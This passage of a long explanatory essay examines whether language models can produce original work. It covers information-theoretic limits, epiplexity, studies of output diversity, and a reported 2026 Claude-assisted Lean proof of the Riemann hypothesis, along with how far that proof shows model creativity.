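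*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar claim without a number, saying that models' autoregressive nature seems to prevent them from reaching transformational creativity. As with planning, autoregression itself can't be the cause, because by the chain rule any probability distribution over text can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. Any limit must come from the training or the data.

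Much of the published criticism of Cropley comes from outside academic research. An unsigned blog post, *AI, Math, and the Myth of Infinite Creativity* (2025), objects that he treats the mechanics of current systems as a universal law, when his mathematics supports a much narrower conclusion about current models under specific assumptions. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collects reactions, mostly from people who run businesses. One of them, Alesha Brown, thinks AI lacks the lived experience behind human art, but she calls this "an argument about agency and depth, not an ironclad mathematical proof". Cropley doesn't appear to have replied to these critics.

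The most useful objection in the article comes from James Lei, the head of a legal platform, who describes creativity as generating ideas and then selecting among them to suit a purpose. Cropley's formula leaves out selection. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's stories is excellent. If it writes 5,000, there is a 99% chance that at least one is excellent, and the difficulty is then recognising it.

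According to Dolan, Cropley also cites studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. Models did better on tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different ideas. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed these tests in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. Models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, though partly because they produced more ideas. The best people still outperformed the models, which fits Cropley's ranking of models below the most creative people, but a current gap isn't evidence of a permanent ceiling.

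### Can a model know more than its data?

Another argument for a ceiling comes from information theory. A photograph may be so blurred that the last digit of a number plate has left no trace in it. Software can sharpen the picture, but it can't recover that digit. The data processing inequality is the general form of this fact. If a model's only contact with the world $W$ is its training data $D$, then its output $O$ satisfies

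$$I(W;O)\le I(W;D),$$

where $I(W;D)$ measures how much, on average, knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. The bridging premise is that a model therefore can't go beyond its data.

The inequality does limit a model without tools. If nothing in its training text bears on whether a new drug damages the liver, the model can't determine this by reasoning. An agent that can order a laboratory test isn't limited in this way.

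But the limit is the information in all the data together, not what the best author knew. If five people answer a question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. A model that learns to predict their answers and gives the most common one can be right more often than any one of them. The inequality also applies only to information about the world, which a poem or a new board game doesn't have to contain.

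The inequality also doesn't account for the work of computing. The number 8633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so in Shannon's theory, learning the factors gives no information to someone who already knows the number. But the factors of a 600-digit number could be extremely valuable. A theorem likewise adds no information, in this sense, to the axioms it follows from. If the inequality ruled out originality, it would also rule out original mathematics by people.

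Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does take account of computing. Their name for it is short for "epistemic complexity", and it measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$, choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

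Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data $X$ with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the other term measures how much information still looks random to this observer.

The table applies the definition to a million bits of different kinds of data, using invented figures for English text.

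| Data | Structure (epiplexity), in bits | Apparent randomness, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Almost none | None |
| Coin tosses | Almost none | 1,000,000 |
| English text | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Output of a secure random-number generator | Almost none | 1,000,000 |

The last row depends on how much time the observer has. An observer with unlimited time could work out the generator's secret starting number and reproduce the whole output from a short program, but one with limited time can't distinguish the output from coin tosses.

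In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a network learns. A rough estimate is the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. With coin tosses, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. Using such measures, they find that running a simple program can create learnable structure. Their examples include cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed local rules.

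Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. An observer with unlimited time can apply these rules step by step and doesn't need to learn anything else. An observer with less time benefits from learning about gliders, groups of five live cells that move one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where an undisturbed glider will be after 4,000 steps, this observer can count 1,000 squares along the diagonal. Gliders aren't part of the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict such data can therefore learn more structure than is contained in the program that generated the data.

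AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level without training on human games. Everything it learned was implicit in the rules, yet the rules were short and its network was large. It learned by searching and playing against itself, so it isn't evidence that imitating text is enough for originality. It is closer to a language model that learns from its own answers after a verifier has checked them.

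Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model has learned will help with a particular task. They therefore answer the claim that computation can't produce anything worth learning, but they don't establish how original any language model is.

### Choosing the punchline first

Next-token training could still make a model less original by doing a poor job of teaching it to use what it knows. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial tasks in which every output could be checked against the training data. One of the paper's examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needs to have it in mind while writing the question.

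The simplest task uses a hidden family tree in which each parent has several children. The training data consists of short sequences that name two children and then their parent. For example, if the training data included "Ann, Bob, Zoe" and "Bob, Cat, Zoe", then "Ann, Cat, Zoe" would be new and valid. The model never sees the tree, so it has to remember which children belong to which parent. In another task, it must name three points that are all connected to one another in a hidden network. The remaining two tasks have no hidden network. The model writes a shuffled list of links that, once put in order, must form a single circle in one task and a single line in the other.

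Nagarajan and colleagues score a model by sampling many outputs and calculating

$$\frac{\text{number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data}}{\text{number of outputs}}.$$

Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are valid, 200 of those are copies from the training data, and 100 of the remaining 500 are repeats, leaving 400 and a score of 0.4. A model that only copies its training data scores zero, and one that keeps repeating a single new answer scores 0.001. Even a perfect generator can score well below one. If exactly 1,000 new answers exist and the generator picks one at random 1,000 times, repeats will reduce its score to about 0.63.

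On all four tasks, Gemma 2B scored higher and copied less after teacherless training than after ordinary next-token training. Teacherless training hides the correct earlier tokens from the model. Diffusion models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once, also produced more varied and original output than next-token models.

The likely cause is similar to the shortcut in the path-star mazes. When a model learns to predict "Zoe", its input under teacher forcing already contains "Ann" and "Cat", so it can look up their parent without learning to choose the parent first. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the task to be easier for next-token training if the parent comes first. But they argue that no order would help in some of their other tasks, because the model has to learn a pattern that involves the whole sequence.

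The paper emphasises that next-token training fails completely in the mazes, whereas here it works but gives mediocre results and needs more data. Models trained this way did produce new, valid answers, so the objective made such answers less frequent but not impossible.

Nagarajan and colleagues also moved the randomness from token sampling to the input. They put a random string, unrelated to the content, before each training example. In testing, they gave the model new random strings and used greedy decoding, which would otherwise produce the same answer every time. The model produced varied and original answers about as well as it did with ordinary sampling, and in some cases better.

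They conjecture that the random string helps the model settle on one idea before it starts, so that it can, for example, choose a joke's punchline and write towards it. Otherwise, the probabilities for the joke's first word have to account for every punchline the model might use. If this is right, some of the apparent conflict between originality and coherence comes from adding randomness one token at a time.

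These results come from small models and simple tasks, and large models trained on ordinary text may behave differently. The new answers also follow the same pattern as the training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues accept that this is a far simpler kind of novelty than people expect in the real world, and they didn't test transformational creativity.

### Different models, similar answers

Large models can each give answers that look original but are much like the other models' answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork. Another asked for a chain of words, each the next one that came to mind. The third asked for ten nouns as unrelated as possible. They scored originality in the first two tests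 by how far the answers were in meaning from the prompt, and in the third by how far apart the ten nouns were in meaning. They also measured how much the answers differed between respondents.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
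| Unrelated nouns | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike. Part of the difference could come from style, so Wenger and Kenett also compared only one-word answers to the first test. Variety was then 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for the people, a smaller but still clear gap. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score increased their variety in the unusual-uses test from 0.459 to 0.576. Even telling them to be as unoriginal as possible increased it to 0.492.

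These models date from 2024, but more recent studies find the same pattern. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 had the best score on the noun test but used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. None of the four creativity tests in the study significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended questions would be. The paper also shows that a simple program that picks words far apart in meaning can score 94.1 on the noun test, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of creativity.

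More capable models aren't necessarily more varied. On one of Schapiro and colleagues' measures of variety, models with better general abilities tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.59). *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and found that the largest commercial and open ones led smaller open models by about 15% in creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas still had a lot in common and tended strongly towards digital technology.

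### Is the objective to blame?

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several things that could make models alike, including shared web data, similar architectures, the next-token objective and similar post-training. The objective is an unlikely cause on its own, because it rewards a model for matching the variety in its training text. Suppose 30% of the metaphors for time in that text compare it to a river. A model that gives "river" a probability of 90% and reduces the alternatives in proportion has an average loss on that word about 1.03 nats higher than a model that gives it 30%. Two models that perfectly matched the range of human answers would differ as much as two randomly chosen people do.

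Real models may not match that range, which may itself be narrow for some prompts. A request to a "helpful assistant" resembles only some of the training text, and the answers in that text may vary less than those of 102 strangers. The sameness may already be present after pretraining, or it may come from later training.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity among a model's answers to pretraining. They compared the answers of four open models at several stages of post-training, using 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. After supervised training on example answers, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was mostly above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Later training on preferences and rewards increased this similarity only modestly.

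Fortier and colleagues then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, or used the images that the model later favoured for those topics. The model still came to favour one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. After a single example comparing time to a sandwich was added, the model did not adopt the comparison and used a river in 48% of cases. Adding one example of the image the model already favoured for each topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich example to learn the new comparison.

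Base models also converged on preferred answers when prompts made them respond like an assistant, without any further training. This is good evidence that the preferences are already in the pretrained weights, but Fortier and colleagues go further and suggest that the preferences may arise naturally from the training objectives. Their preliminary check found that how often an image occurs in the pretraining text can't by itself predict the model's favourites, so copying common phrases doesn't fully explain them. But without a comparison of base models trained on the same text with different objectives, we can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the text.

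Post-training also affects how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. Two lines of the model went through the same sequence of training methods with different data and lost different amounts of variety. The loss was in the weights and didn't depend on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Both studies could be right if pretraining makes some outputs more likely than others and post-training makes those outputs more likely still.

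If the loss of variety is in the weights, changing the sampling can only partly reverse it. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* reports that in Wenger and Kenett's later work, higher temperatures made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. A higher temperature makes unusual images more likely, but it also makes wrong words more likely in the middle of a sentence. Nagarajan and colleagues used random strings, which could in principle vary the idea without affecting the grammar, but they tested this only on small artificial tasks.

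## What do mathematical results obtained with AI show about novelty?

A language model that relies on stock metaphors, such as comparing time to a river, might still find a new proof. Proofs are also easier to judge than metaphors, because their validity doesn't depend on the reader's taste. Language models helped solve many open mathematical problems in 2026, so mathematics is a good place to test two recent arguments about what such models can't discover.

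### Two arguments that make predictions

Turing Award winner Richard Sutton thinks discovery requires a system to generate different options, test them and keep the ones that work. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he accepts that ordinary generative models produce plenty of variations, but compares their output to the paper in an old joke, which is good only where it isn't new. In his view, the models can't identify the good variations, so they lose any valuable novelty as soon as they produce it.

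Sutton limits this claim to models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. A person can do the evaluation, or the output can be checked against a clear goal such as checkmate, a valid formal proof or a working program. He credits AlphaGo, the coding agent Claude Code and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, with "true creativity and true discovery" because their output is tested against such a goal. He therefore predicts that important discoveries will come only from models combined with some form of evaluation.

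Evaluation matters because it can greatly reduce the search for a proof. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten candidates for each step and only one that is valid. A system that can test only complete proofs faces $10^{100}$ combinations, while one that can test each step separately needs at most 1,000 tests.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a different argument in his position paper "LLMs can't jump". According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction (drawing conclusions from fixed rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (proposing a cause for something surprising). Zahavy grants that models can deduce, generalise and pick the explanation that fits best, as a doctor picks the disease that best fits the symptoms. But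 he thinks they can't invent a cause for which no linguistic template exists yet.

Zahavy's main example is general relativity. He thinks a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't have come up with those assumptions. Models learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory left almost none to reduce. Its one known failure was that it couldn't explain a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined what a person would feel while falling freely or standing in an accelerating lift, and a language model has no bodily experience to draw on.

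The claim about errors is open to question. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's earlier theory of special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. A system that searched for contradictions between theories could have found this one without new data, although finding the contradiction is much easier than finding the theory that resolves it.

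### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important test case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots,$$

and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every $s$ with $\zeta(s)=0$ has a real part of exactly ½.

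These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. There are about 2.2 quintillion primes below $10^{20}$. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived in 1976 limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about 18 billion, or less than one part in a hundred million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations certified the statement and proof of the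 classical hypothesis as correct the next day: the Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics.

### What the computer checks cover

A file can pass Lean's checks and still prove the wrong theorem. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports that, eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof of this kind: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

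Alpöge took the statement from Mathlib rather than writing his own. It came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the Mathlib statement.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and lemmas behind them. He ran the checks with Claude Code, but the checkers are not language models. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check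 new results* describes Lean's checker as an older, "hyper-literal" kind of program. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with only 76,000 lines. It proves the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledges that his original code contains many unnecessary developments. The code's length is therefore a poor measure of how deep the argument is. He has also said he was joking when he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure many newspapers repeated.

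### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method sets an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation using a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,100 has at most 1,100 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 110 solutions.

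Calculus provides the repeated zeros, because a polynomial has one wherever both it and its derivative are zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the new proof replaces this step with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of a repeated zero. In the announcement, as quoted by the blog thezvi, Alpöge writes that Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. He expects this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of others.

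Alpöge says his contribution was to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified problem and find the right setting for them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also credits him with finding the chain and Claude with working out its length. But Alpöge says the simplified problem "led us to examine" such chains, so it is unclear who thought of them. One of the starting ideas may have come from another AI system, because thezvi traces the first entry in Alpöge's timeline to an OpenAI announcement on 6 October.

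It is easier to tell who wrote the text. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Seventeen million lines in 41 days is about 415,000 a day, so Claude must have written nearly all of them.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that the company held the largest stock market debut in history the day before the announcement. Alpöge discussed the timing with Anthropic's chief executive and says that a cynical reading of it is false. Anyone can run the checkers, so none of this casts doubt on the proof. It matters more for the division of credit, which rests on Alpöge's word and a summary that Claude wrote. Alpöge warns that his description of Claude's part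 might make no sense, because he isn't yet an expert in that mathematics. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that the published documents don't include a procedure that the public could repeat with a subscription.

### How much of the proof do people understand?

Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet (quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*). People have since made progress with the outline. Rubinstein has published a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. MeteoWeb reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note on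 the core of the argument on 2 December.

There are also two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, no independent person has fully reviewed them.

Some mathematicians doubt that a result in this form is worth much to mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compared the method to strip-mining (The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be an achievement in helicopter technology, not mountaineering (The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

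These are reasonable complaints about what mathematicians want from a proof, but they don't show that the proof lacks new ideas. Tao's complaint may also become less true as people study the shorter versions. A method that extends to other problems is more likely to contain something worth learning. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider class of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and that someone still has to confirm it states them correctly.

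### Does the proof refute the claim that models produce nothing new?

The proof is very strong evidence against the claim that no system built on a language model can contribute a new and valid idea. Lean verified that the proof is valid, and its novelty is almost as certain because nobody had published a proof before.

An unpublished proof could still have influenced the model, but nothing suggests that Claude had seen the one Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on. According to Understanding AI, Masullo was working without AI and had shown a draft to other mathematicians months earlier. His approach is distinct, according to thezvi, who also reports that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

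A sceptic could also say that Alpöge had the ideas and Claude filled in the details. Alpöge denies this, and he had some reason to claim more of the credit, although his employer had a reason to want Claude to get it. Even if all the main ideas were his, he couldn't have found the thousands of intermediate results himself in six weeks, especially in fields he says he hasn't mastered.

Perhaps the best remaining defence is that the proof only interpolates between existing ideas, since both theta lifts and Stepanov's method are in the literature. But most human mathematics also combines existing ideas. If this proof counts as interpolation, a system that can only interpolate may still be able to solve the most famous problem in the field.

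The result doesn't extend to every kind of language model. Claude has had a great deal of post-training, and the proof was too long for any context window, so it had to be stored in files. A base model working alone might be unable to do anything similar. But in mathematics, it is now hard to believe Cropley's claim that language models can't exceed the level of a good amateur.

### Did the verifier make the difference?

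The proof fits Sutton's prediction, because Claude worked with a mathematician and a proof checker. Kit Yates, a mathematician, suggests the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37 (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). AlphaGo is one of Sutton's examples of a system that makes discoveries.

But a proof checker does only part of the evaluation that a discovery needs. It checks whether a step is valid, not whether the step helps to complete the proof. In the example with 100 steps, suppose that three of the ten candidates at each step are valid and that only one of the three leads to the proof. The checker then leaves $3^{100}$ routes, or about $5\times10^{47}$, and choosing between them requires another method of evaluation.

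At first Alpöge could do much of this choosing. Towards the end, by his account, Claude was well ahead of him, so much of the judgement about which steps were promising must have come from the model. That counts against the claim that language models can't recognise a good new idea. It's unclear how much Claude used Lean during the search rather than only afterwards, so Lean's contribution is hard to estimate.

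An earlier attempt on the hypothesis suggests the same conclusion. Anthropic says it asked Claude to work on the problem, and that Claude failed but found a different new result in the process. Claude offered to write this result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. If this account is accurate, Claude recognized that a result nobody had asked for was worth keeping, which is the step Sutton thinks generative models lack.

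Sutton can reply, consistently with how he states his claim, that it was never about systems like Claude, because a model that reviews its own reasoning isn't purely generative. But then his argument applies to few of the systems that mathematicians now use, and the training objective doesn't determine which ones. A fair test would give the same model the same open problems with and without a proof checker, and count the valid solutions in each case.

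### Did the proof need a new framework?

The case is easier to reconcile with Zahavy's claim. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so it is a deduction in the strict sense, and Zahavy already accepts that models can deduce. The proof also had a template, since Alpöge himself describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's.

Before the proof existed, Tao said in a March interview quoted by Understanding AI that mathematicians were fairly sure the hypothesis needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. The part of the proof that people understand so far looks more like a new connection. Root.cz describes a surprising link between the primes, elliptic curves and theta functions. In Boden's terms, that would be combinational or exploratory creativity rather than transformational creativity.

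It is too early to be sure whether the proof's chains of theta lifts are a new framework. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had found many familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a related result, but at first glance he thought this one used something "completely different", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. If the chains turn into a general method with its own questions, mathematicians may later describe them as a new framework.

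This uncertainty also means that no result can refute Zahavy's claim unless he says in advance what would count as an idea without a template. Once someone has put an idea into words, a critic can usually find an earlier idea that resembles it. Even general relativity used a geometry that Riemann had developed some sixty years before. Forecasts are easier to refute. In October, Tao said that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050, but thezvi records that Alpöge announced the proof 35 days later.

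### OpenAI's mathematical results

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a model had settled a somewhat famous problem. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706.

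Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that, according to OpenAI, the others could contain errors. Even if all 722 manuscripts are correct, we can't calculate the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it failed to solve.

On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the related result that Keating had in mind. It is the claim that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Riemann's own hypothesis is that every zero either has real part exactly ½ or is a negative even number. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis follows from the full one, so the Lean proof of November guarantees that it is true, whether or not OpenAI's argument is sound.

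Keating calls the quasi-Riemann proof "a colossal shock". He says it combines many things that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His description suggests how a model could find something new without inventing a new kind of mathematics. A field may contain thousands of half-explored ideas, and a model trained on all of them can try combinations that no person would have time for.

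### Has any AI asked a question this good?

Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was still incapable of genuine creativity. The researcher's reason was that nobody had heard of an AI independently coming up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that people have never changed the standard for AI so frantically. He adds that current systems fail this new standard almost by definition, because a problem takes many years to acquire that kind of prestige and the best models have been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year.

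The history of the hypothesis supports him. Riemann raised it in 1859, David Hilbert put it on his list of the most important open problems in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for it in 2000. Nobody in 1860 could have known it would become the most famous problem in mathematics. Most mathematicians also never ask a question that important, and few people would say they lack creativity because of it.

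The charge of moving the goalposts is fair against people who used to say that AI could never prove such a theorem, but not against those who have always thought that asking questions is harder than answering them. Riemann chose what to ask, while Alpöge and Claude worked on a problem that mathematicians had described as important for 167 years.

Researchers could test within about five years whether models can ask good questions. They could have mathematicians rate new questions from models and from colleagues without knowing the source of each, then check five years later which questions people are still working on.
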